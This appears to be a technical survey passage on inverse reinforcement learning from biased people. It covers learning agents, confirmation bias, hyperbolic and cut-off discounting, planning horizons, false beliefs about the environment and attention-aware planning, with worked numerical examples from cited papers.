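If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, the observer is guaranteed to learn only the best action. When there is one state, the observer can do this by guessing that the best action is whatever the person did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a simple case to prove that no method can guarantee learning more than the best action. In that case, someone who always picks the first option would behave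 the same whether they valued all the options equally or valued only that one.

The observer can learn more from someone whose estimates of the reward converge to the truth and who always chooses noisily according to the current estimates. The method is to count how often the person has taken each action and invert the softmax rule:

r(a) = (1/β) · ln(share of choices that went to a) + constant

Early mistakes distort the shares, but later choices gradually outweigh them, and the average error tends to zero as long as the person keeps trying every action. The observer also has to know β. Stronger guarantees about how quickly the observer can match the person's choice probabilities are still conjectures.

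Both results depend on the person eventually learning the right values. If the person has a stable bias, their estimates converge to the wrong values, and the same counting method recovers those wrong values. The most useful evidence is therefore whether errors fade with practice. An analyst can compare early and late visits to the same state, or beginners with people who have done the task for years.

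### When actions alone cannot settle the question

Some biases stop people from learning, so settled behaviour does not show that learning has succeeded. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, simulate people with confirmation bias, who tend to see a failure as a success when it comes from an option they already trust. They prove that such a person can stick with a worse option forever. In one simulation, the biased people had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

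They also prove that an observer who sees only actions cannot detect certain simpler biases. Suppose a person chooses between two options that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but notices only half of the successes. The person learns rates of 40 and 20 per cent, and behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options actually succeed at those rates. Statistical classifiers trained on simulated records of both kinds of people did no better than guessing, at 50 per cent accuracy. An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the two kinds of people apart, which is a good reason to record outcomes as well as actions.

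Biechy and colleagues propose that an observer test for confirmation bias by making a person's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations with a very strong bias, the test reliably separated the two groups within 16 to 27 rounds. It can fail completely for a person who misses half of the successes, and nobody has tried it on real people. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row too disruptive for ordinary use, and say researchers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with the person's consent, using counter-evidence the person can verify.

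## Correcting for short foresight and changing plans

Once an analyst suspects a particular bias, the learner needs a model of it. For short-sightedness, the model must specify how much weight, w(t), the person gives to a reward t steps away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three common forms of w(t). With a discount factor, the weight shrinks by the same proportion at every step. With a cut-off, rewards count fully for h steps and not at all after that. With hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then slowly.

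All three can make someone choose a small reward nearby over a larger one further away. Suppose one goal is worth 1 and is two steps away, and another is worth 3 and is eight steps away. The table shows how much each goal seems to be worth from this starting point and from one ten steps further back.

| Model | Weight w(t) | Near and far goal from the start | Near and far goal from ten steps further back |
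|---|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | 0.7ᵗ | 0.49 and 0.17 | 0.014 and 0.005 |
| Cut-off | 1 up to step 5, then 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1/(1 + 2t) | 0.20 and 0.18 | 0.04 and 0.08 |

From the original starting point, all three people prefer the near goal. From further back, the person with a low discount factor still prefers it, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the far one, and the person with a cut-off can't see either. The hyperbolic discounter would choose the far goal if its reward were above 3.4, and the person with a low discount factor would choose it if the reward were above 8.5, but no reward would be large enough for the person with the cut-off. An analyst who can vary the distances and rewards can therefore tell the models apart.

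### A goal beyond the horizon

Suppose the person with the cut-off chooses noisily, with β = 2.2. To this person, the near goal looks worth 1 and the far goal nothing, so they pick the near goal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)), or about 90 per cent of the time. A learner that treats the person as seeing both goals and not discounting inverts the softmax rule and infers that the near goal is worth ln(0.9/0.1)/2.2 ≈ 1 more than the far one, when it is really worth 2 less.

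A learner that knows about the cut-off avoids this mistake but still can't work out what the far goal is worth. That goal had no effect on the person's choices, so the learner keeps its initial belief about the goal's value. It would need to see the person choose from somewhere closer, with both goals within the planning horizon. There, the person would pick the goal worth 3 about 99 per cent of the time. In this example, unlike in Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, the short horizon hides information about the reward.

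The horizon is also hard to infer from behaviour in a badly chosen environment. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments in which behaviour reveals the limits on a person's planning.

### Plans that change as time passes

Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. If the weight on a reward d days away is 1/(1 + d), then $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, and the person takes the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, the $100 feels like 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 like 110/32 = $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. With these numbers, the preference reverses when the $100 is nine days away, and on the thirtieth day the person takes the $100.

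A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because an extra month of delay shrinks both sums by the same proportion. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to reversals. People with a cut-off can also change their plans when a distant goal comes within it.

Hyperbolic discounters also differ in whether they expect to change their minds. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit, worth 30, arrives one step after the exercise. Going home is worth nothing. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan looks worthwhile from home:

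−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is at the gym, the exercise is immediate and no longer seems worth it:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

A naive planner assumes their future self will stick to the plan, so they join the gym and then go home without exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees the change of mind and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

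A learner that assumes stable preferences would draw the wrong conclusion from either of the first two people. It could explain the unused membership only as a mistake or as a sign that joining is enjoyable in itself. It would infer from the sophisticated person's refusal to join that the benefits of exercise are not worth the effort. But without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 to both people.

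### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built naive and sophisticated planning into a learner. Their planner chooses noisily according to expected utility, where U is the utility of an action (the reward, in IRL terms) and d is its delay from the present:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The second equation adds the discounted utility of the current action to the expected utility of what follows. The constant k sets how steeply the person discounts, and k = 0 means no discounting. When the person actually chooses, d is zero.

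The two kinds of planner differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. A naive planner predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if their future self will still measure delays from today. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because their future self will treat that moment as the present.

The planner may also have false beliefs. Evans and colleagues represent its beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, which the planner updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. The learner jointly infers the utilities, the starting beliefs, the discount constant k, the noise level β, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or does not discount. It starts with uniform priors over a grid of possible values and calculates how well each combination explains the recorded actions.

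In the test cases, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop, where she stops and eats. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards.

The following numbers, which are invented for illustration, show how both walks can come from the same preferences. Donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 4. The cafe is worth 3 on arrival and 9 a step later, for a total of 12. With k = 1, Alice's view of the two changes as she walks:

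| Alice's position | Donuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Start: donuts 5 steps away, cafe 7 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| Donuts 2 steps away, cafe 4 | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Donuts 1 step away, cafe 3 | 3.00 | 2.55 |

Alice prefers the cafe until the last step before the donut shop. Beth foresees that she would also give in on that route. If the detour puts the cafe nine steps away, the cafe is still worth 1.12 to her at the start, more than the 0.81 she expects from Alice's route or the 1.00 from another branch of the donut shop four steps away. If there were no detour, Beth would go straight to that branch, since she would end up eating donuts anyway.

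From Alice's walk, the learner concludes that she either chooses very randomly or is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out towards it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was shut.

In one case, the same person eats donuts in two episodes and goes to the cafe in one. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

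### Comparing the learner with human judges

Evans and colleagues invented these episodes, so they had no real person's preferences to check the learner's conclusions against. Instead, they compared the conclusions with those of human judges.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated several explanations for it. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's walk was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's, that she avoided it. However, participants had already seen two episodes suggesting that the person preferred the cafe, which made temptation a natural explanation.

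The second experiment left out those episodes and asked people to write their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained a version of Alice's walk, and 40 explained a version of Beth's. They now gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation. Some suggested, for example, that Alice didn't know about a closer donut shop, or that she liked the second one better. The learner ranked the same three explanations highest. It also gave temptation less weight than false beliefs or preferences, because temptation explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

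In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two visits to the donut shop. Twenty-seven people (54 per cent) thought that the person in the episodes preferred the cafe, which is close to the learner's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 points, but it should be about 14 for a sample of 50, so the result is consistent with an even split. It is still some evidence that people don't simply count choices, because if they did, most would have said donuts.

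Agreement with human judges does not show that the learner has inferred the true preference, because both could share a mistaken assumption, such as that anyone who walks towards a vegetarian cafe but eats a donut must have given in to temptation. Evans and colleagues list developing a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

A 2015 follow-up paper, described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, extended the approach to other kinds of limited planning, including "greedy" or "myopic" planners and people who plan by running random simulations. Evans (2017) argues in a set of slides that standard IRL can be arbitrarily wrong about biased people, even in simple problems involving procrastination or temptation, but that a modified learner can recover their true preferences.

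### Two reward functions in one person

Models other than hyperbolic discounting can also explain why people change plans. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models each person as having two reward functions, one for fast, automatic reactions (system 1) and one for slow deliberation (system 2). For someone on a diet, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2.

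The person maximises the system 2 reward minus the cost of self-control, which is a constant, ψ, times the system 1 reward that the person gives up. If the snack is for now, the donut scores −1 and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ, so the person chooses the smoothie only if ψ is below 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, system 1 discounts the donut more heavily than system 2 discounts the diet. With discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would therefore eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

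Peysakhovich simulated such a person on a grid with one donut and one smoothie, using ψ = 5. The person walked around the donut to reach the smoothie when they started in the corner of the grid, but ate the donut when they started close to it. Standard IRL inferred that the person liked donuts, even when given the true discount rates and plenty of data. An assistant relying on that result would offer donuts to a dieter who was trying to avoid them.

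A learner with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 gave donuts a positive reward. Peysakhovich also simulated learners whose model was slightly wrong, using two versions of the model. In the sophisticated version, the cost of self-control takes the person's later self-control into account, while the naive version ignores it. A learner that assumed the naive version got a sophisticated person's preferences wrong, but one that assumed the sophisticated version ranked a naive person's preferences correctly.

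Peysakhovich's model also identifies which preferences an assistant should serve, but only by assuming that the system 2 reward represents what the person truly wants. With hyperbolic discounting, the analyst has to choose between what the person planned in advance and what they did at the time. Evans and colleagues avoid favouring either moment by comparing total utilities without discounting.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

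Suppose that the learner knows exactly how a person discounts, how noisy their choices are, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how likely they are to take each action in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that it still can't determine the reward. Softmax choices depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour whenever their action values are related by

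Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate show that, for naive and sophisticated planners, this is the only ambiguity.

The same ambiguity exists for people who discount exponentially, but it does little harm because all the reward functions that fit their behaviour lead to the same best actions, as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same. With a hyperbolic discounter, the analyst usually wants to know what the person would do without the bias. This means applying a different discount function to the inferred reward, and reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can then lead to different answers.

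The gym example shows how. The second column of numbers below is an invented alternative to the rewards used by Skalse and Abate.

| Outcome | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the gym | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Benefit after exercising | 30 | 30 |
| Total for joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −2 |

With weights of 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth 1 viewed from home under either reward function. At the gym, exercising is worse than going home by 1 under both. A naive planner would therefore behave the same way under both reward functions, and so would a sophisticated one. But someone who didn't discount should join and exercise under the original rewards, and stay at home under the alternative ones. We couldn't tell which advice is right from data in this setting, however much we collected.

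According to Skalse and Abate, in nearly every environment where an episode must end within a fixed number of steps, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless the person's weight on the next step, w(1), equals γ. The result applies to naive, sophisticated and resolute planners, and to foresight cut-offs as well as hyperbolic discounting.

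The theorem proves that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. Few people would believe that going home from a gym is worth −30. A learner could reject this reward function by assuming that going home has the same value from anywhere. Other rivals would remain, including one in which exercise is mildly pleasant and its after-effects are unpleasant.

Economists call assumptions of this kind exclusion restrictions. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study how much these restrictions help with a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting, in which people are assumed to be sophisticated. A reward t steps away has a weight of b · δᵗ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and b is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. Without exclusion restrictions, for every combination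 of b and δ, some set of utilities reproduces the choices exactly, so the fit can't show whether someone is biased towards the present.

For example, someone goes to the gym on half of all days, for a benefit of 30 that arrives the next day. If they give tomorrow's benefit its full weight, the effort must have a disutility of 30. If they give it half weight, the disutility must be 15. Observing how often they go when the benefit changes but the effort does not would help to separate the two explanations.

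With two suitable restrictions, Abbring and colleagues can narrow the possibilities to a finite number of combinations, and in principle usually to the correct one. In their simulations, however, realistic amounts of data gave a precise estimate of b · δ but poor estimates of b and δ separately, because both affect the choices used to estimate them in largely the same way.

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for more direct evidence of present bias. One option is to offer the same pair of rewards at different delays and see whether the preference reverses. Another is to see whether people will restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away savings. The second test can detect only people who expect to change their minds, because a naive planner sees no need for the restriction.

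### Learning from people with different horizons

Comparing several people who want the same thing can also separate impatience from goals. In intensive care, for example, some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) interpret the quicker approach as a sign of a lower discount factor. Their method infers one reward function for the whole group and a separate discount factor for each person.

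Each additional person adds more equations than unknowns. With noisy-rational choices, the learner has one equation for every combination of person, state and action. The unknowns are the reward of each state and the long-run value of each state to each person. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, one person gives 20 equations and 20 unknowns, while three people give 60 equations and 40 unknowns. The extra equations can rule out wrong discount factors, because the equations usually have no solution when the discount factors are wrong.

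Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated worlds, with exact knowledge of each person's policy. In the simplest world, two people's policies were not enough to identify their discount factors, because every pair of discount factors they tried was consistent with some reward function. About 40 per cent of those reward functions performed poorly on new tasks. With three people, only the true discount factors fitted in all three worlds.

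In practice, the method has to allow small errors when matching policies, so it accepts more wrong answers. Yao and colleagues also tested a version for people who choose perfectly. In the simplest world, it estimated the discount factors as about 0, 0.35 and 1, which put the three people in the right order but did not match the true values. The inferred rewards still worked well on similar tasks in most cases.

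The method assumes that everyone has the same goals. If one doctor takes patients off ventilators earlier than others do out of greater concern about infection, the method will attribute the difference to impatience. It also assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't cover people whose plans change.

### Whether better predictions mean better rewards

Researchers have tested methods with limited horizons on records of real people's behaviour, but mostly measured how well the methods predicted that behaviour. The largest test, which Rawat and Rust describe, is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024). Its method assumes that a traveller chooses noisily for a fixed number of steps and then follows the best route to the destination. With a horizon of ten steps, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent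 faster than a standard method with an unlimited horizon.

The ten-step model still evaluates the whole journey, and its horizon marks only where it stops treating choices as noisy, so this result does not mean that travellers look only ten steps ahead. Barnes and colleagues hypothesise that people may consider many routes nearby and use approximations further away. The improvement in accuracy was small. In the test cities, the ten-step model matched 50.3 per cent of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1 per cent for the best model with an unlimited horizon.

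The same project shows how a reward function can improve predictions without describing what people value. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This corrected the route, but drivers presumably didn't value the gate itself.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) allow a person's foresight to change from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method trains several policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. Each policy uses a learned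 estimate for rewards beyond its horizon. A separate network, called a router, sets how much weight each policy gets in each state.

The table shows how often the person took the action that each method ranked most likely, in episodes the researchers held back from training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed horizon | 0.610 | 0.654 |
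| Mixture of horizons, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of horizons, varying by state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Modeling limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, but there is little sign that it improved the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues trained the router only after learning the reward, so the gain from letting the mixture vary by state came entirely from a better model of planning. Direct imitation, which infers no reward, predicted actions even better.

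The inferred reward function also changed little. It correlated with the standard method's reward function at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the same method agreed with each other only slightly better than this for pedestrians, and about equally well for drivers. Both methods may have found roughly the right reward, or both may have made similar mistakes. Since participants were playing for a score, comparing the inferred reward with the scoring rules would test this more directly.

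The inferred horizons also may not measure real foresight. Among pedestrians, people with higher anxiety scores had less variable horizons, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for performance. More impulsive drivers lengthened their horizons more when they were close to another car, but this measure was not very consistent between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the inferred horizons by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their horizons.

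Short horizons can also help simply because data are scarce, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss involved. The person in their proof plans perfectly with a discount factor of γ₀, while the learner assumes a lower value, γ. With probability at least 1 − ε, the reward lost by following the learner's policy is no more than

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(|S||Π|/2ε) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

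Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of recorded choices, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could fit. The first term represents error from having too little data, and it grows as γ rises, partly because |Π| does. The second term represents error from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ equals γ₀.

The formula suggests a way to check whether a short best-fitting horizon comes from the person's short foresight or from a lack of data. The first term shrinks as N grows, so for a person with full foresight, the best-fitting horizon should lengthen as the analyst adds data. If it stays short even with a lot of data, the person is more likely to be short-sighted.

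## Correcting for false beliefs about how the environment works

A person can cross an old bridge to reach a prize, or take a safe path to something worth 2. If the bridge collapses, the fall costs 10. The person believes that the bridge holds with probability 0.9, although the true figure is 0.3, and decides to cross. If the prize is worth R, crossing looks at least as good to this person as the safe path when

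0.9 × R − 0.1 × 10 ≥ 2

Any R above 3.33 satisfies this, so a prize worth 3.4 is enough to explain the choice. A learner that assumes the person knows the true odds uses

0.3 × R − 0.7 × 10 ≥ 2

and infers that R is at least 30.

An assistant that relied on this estimate could give dangerous advice. Suppose the same prize lies beyond a second bridge, which really does hold half the time. Using a prize value of 30, the assistant would calculate that crossing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 and recommend it. But if the prize is worth only 3.4, crossing is worth −3.3 and the person should take the safe path.

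Researchers use the term "internal dynamics" for how a person believes the environment works. The noisy-rational model assumes that these match the real dynamics. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that people could follow this model perfectly only if they knew the exact value of every action.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, apply an existing bound to the damage. If T is the real dynamics and T̃ the internal dynamics, then policies learned with and without allowing for the difference can differ in true reward by at most

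γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

Here Rmax is the largest reward, and the last factor is the sum of the errors in the believed probabilities for the state and action where that sum is largest. The person on the bridge overestimates one probability by 0.6 and underestimates the other by 0.6, so the errors add up to 1.2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 108 times Rmax. The values of any two policies differ by at most 20 times Rmax at that discount factor, so the bound is informative only if the errors add up to less than about 0.22.

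In Hong and colleagues' grids, the change in behaviour was a more reliable guide to the damage than the size of the belief error, because some false beliefs barely affect behaviour.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer can't infer from a single crossing both how much the person values the prize and how safe they think the bridge is. If the person thinks the bridge holds with probability p, they cross when the prize's value to them, R, is at least 12/p − 10. Any p above zero is therefore consistent with crossing if R is large enough. An observer who already knows R can narrow down the person's belief. Someone who crosses for a prize worth 5 must think the bridge holds at least 80 per cent of the time. If they refuse to cross for a prize worth 3, they must think it holds no more than about 92 per cent of the time.

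*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning. The algorithm estimates a person's internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards, and ordinary IRL then uses those dynamics to infer the reward in a new task. Fitting a model to the recorded outcomes instead would recover the real dynamics, because the outcomes show what happened after each action rather than what the person expected to happen.

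The algorithm estimates the internal dynamics, T, which are the same in every task, and a set of action values, Qᵢ, for each task i. The softmax rule with β = 1 converts these values into action probabilities, and the algorithm looks for values that make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

Without a further condition, the values could fit the actions while T remained arbitrary. Reddy and colleagues therefore require the values to be those that a person with beliefs T would calculate from the known reward Rᵢ. This means that the soft Bellman equation must hold with T in place of the real dynamics, so the following error must be zero for every state and action:

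δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Vᵢ(s′)]

The bridge example combines the two parts. Suppose the prize is known to be worth 5 and the person crosses 82 per cent of the time. The model matches that percentage if crossing seems better than the safe path by ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. The Bellman condition makes the value of crossing 5T − 10(1 − T), where T is now the believed chance that the bridge holds, and the safe path is worth 2. The difference is 15T − 12, which equals 1.5 when T is 0.9.

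In larger problems, it is difficult to enforce the condition exactly, so the algorithm minimises a cost that includes a penalty for breaking it:

cost = −Σᵢ Σ ln πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σᵢ Σₛ,ₐ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first term is small when the recorded actions are likely, and the second is small when the values are consistent with the beliefs. The constant ρ weights the second term. When there are too many states to check, the algorithm computes the penalty on a random sample of them.

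Training on one task usually isn't enough. If the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain every button press by assuming they expected it to take them straight there. With several targets, this explanation fails because the same button pressed in the same place can't lead straight to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues also use what they call an action-intent prior, which assumes that the person has confused the available actions with one another:

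T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) · f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a expects the result of action b. In a grid with 49 cells and 4 actions, a full table of beliefs has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while f has only 49 × 4 × 4 = 784.

This prior suits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but it can't represent the false belief about the bridge. Crossing really leads to the prize 30 per cent of the time and the safe path never does, so no mixture of the two can lead there 90 per cent of the time.

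Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, with simulated people who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Some had the same confusion everywhere, while for others it varied from cell to cell. The algorithm received 1,000 attempts at each training task. Its estimates of people's beliefs improved with more tasks, and were much better when the confusion was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

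Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning on people who had the same confusion everywhere about what the buttons did. They measured how much true reward a policy would collect if it maximised the inferred reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that people knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward. The same algorithm learned it accurately when it used estimates of what people believed the buttons did.

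These simulated people suited the method well because they chose actions by the rule the algorithm assumed. Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. They tested whether the estimated beliefs could help players control the spacecraft, but did not test reward inference.

The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which may be reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it unintuitive. But a beginner's beliefs can change with every attempt. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) proposes estimating both the person's starting belief and a rule for how it changes, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely.

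### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Tasks with known goals aren't always available. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the person's beliefs and the real dynamics as three unknowns, and estimate them all from the same demonstrations. Apart from the starting states, the likelihood of the record is

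Π π(a | s; r, T̃) · T(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the probability of each action, which depends on the reward r and the internal dynamics T̃. The second is the probability of each recorded outcome, which depends only on the real dynamics T. The algorithm adjusts all the unknowns in small steps to increase the likelihood.

The original purpose was to learn more from limited data. If an expert never takes a certain action, that is evidence about where the action leads, even though the data contain no examples of it. This reasoning works only if the expert's beliefs about the environment are correct, and Reddy and colleagues note that Herman and colleagues assumed this in their experiments.

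For comparison, Reddy and colleagues used a variant that estimated the reward and the person's possibly false beliefs together. In the grid with mixed-up buttons, it did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

The bridge shows why joint estimation is difficult. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to a person who believes that the bridge holds with probability 0.9. With β = 1, they cross 65 per cent of the time. Other combinations of belief and prize produce exactly the same percentage:

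| Believed chance that the bridge holds | Value of the prize |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 |
| 0.3 | 32 |

Changing a known penalty could show which row is right, but observing more crossings of the same bridge wouldn't. Suppose the penalty for a fall rises from 10 to 20. Someone who thinks the bridge holds 90 per cent of the time would see the value of crossing drop by 1 and would cross 40 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks it holds 30 per cent of the time would see a drop of 7 and almost never cross. For this test, the learner needs to know β and how bad the person considers a fall before and after the change, but not the value of the prize.

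Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, had more success with joint estimation by asking people to rate a robot's behaviour. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner can't grip hardwood floors, and an owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the hardwood living room. A learner that assumes the owner knows might infer that the owner wants the robot to go in and get stuck.

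The model assumes that people rate a robot by comparing its actions with what they would expect it to do, given their own goals and beliefs. The expected rating is the maximum rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person gave to the robot's actions. For example, if a robot makes two moves to which the person gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the expected rating on a ten-point scale is 6. The algorithm starts with separate priors over rewards and beliefs, and uses the ratings to update both.

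Gong and Zhang tested this on simulated people who, for example, believed that a robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed, and on real people whom the robot's appearance had misled. Their method recovered preferences better than both a variant of Herman and colleagues' method and IRL with the true dynamics. Methods that ignored the false beliefs could infer the opposite of what people wanted. Using ratings may have made the problem easier, because the robot behaved randomly, showing people actions they would never have chosen themselves.

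### Planning with a model that leaves things out

People can also act on the wrong dynamics without having a settled false belief. Planning takes effort, so they may leave out details that they could have noticed or already know. Rane and colleagues describe someone who wants coffee from a bakery in an enclosed courtyard. The only way in is through an unlocked building, but the person doesn't realise this and goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes the person knows about the building would infer that they prefer fast food.

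Rane and colleagues built mazes in which some blocks contained a passage, marked in a slightly lighter colour. Simulated people either used the passages or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a person who overlooked the passages could reach their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Standard IRL confidently inferred that they preferred the other goal, which they had visited twice. A learner that considered both views of the maze and inferred the person's view and reward together got the preference right.

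The joint learner succeeded because the three mazes together contained enough information. It had only two views to choose from, and in the maze where the person could reach both goals without a passage, the person's choice showed which goal they preferred.

One hundred people watched the same routes and inferred the walkers' preferences. In the hardest case, 70 per cent were right, and in each of the other three, at least 98 per cent were. However, the participants knew from the instructions that some walkers might overlook the passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have considered that possibility without being told.

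Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model how people choose what to leave out. A driver picks a set of objects, C, to pay attention to, and then plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking each set is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σᵢ λᵢ · φᵢ(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is the reward the driver would actually get by following the resulting plan, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents mental effort. In the last term, which represents habits of attention, φᵢ counts the objects of type i (such as ice patches) in the set, and λᵢ is negative if the driver tends to ignore them. The driver picks the set once, at the start of each trip, so they ignore any object left out of it for the whole trip.

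In a simple driving game, a driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. A car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver who ignores ice between two cones therefore loses about 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. Ignoring ice between two parked cars loses about 0.4 × 200 = 80, because a crash also forfeits the 100 points for reaching the goal. A habit of −10 is strong enough to make a driver overlook the ice between the cones but not the ice between the cars, while a habit of −100 can make them overlook both.

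To infer the habits, the algorithm looks for the values of λ that make the recorded trips most likely, adding up over every set of objects that the driver might have picked:

P(record | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) · Πₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips for each. The algorithm estimated the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars less well. A crash is serious enough that most drivers will attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour contains little information about those habits.

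Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. They let it fit one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, as well as the discount factor and two kinds of random error, and gave it the true reward for everything else. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly crossed the first one and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

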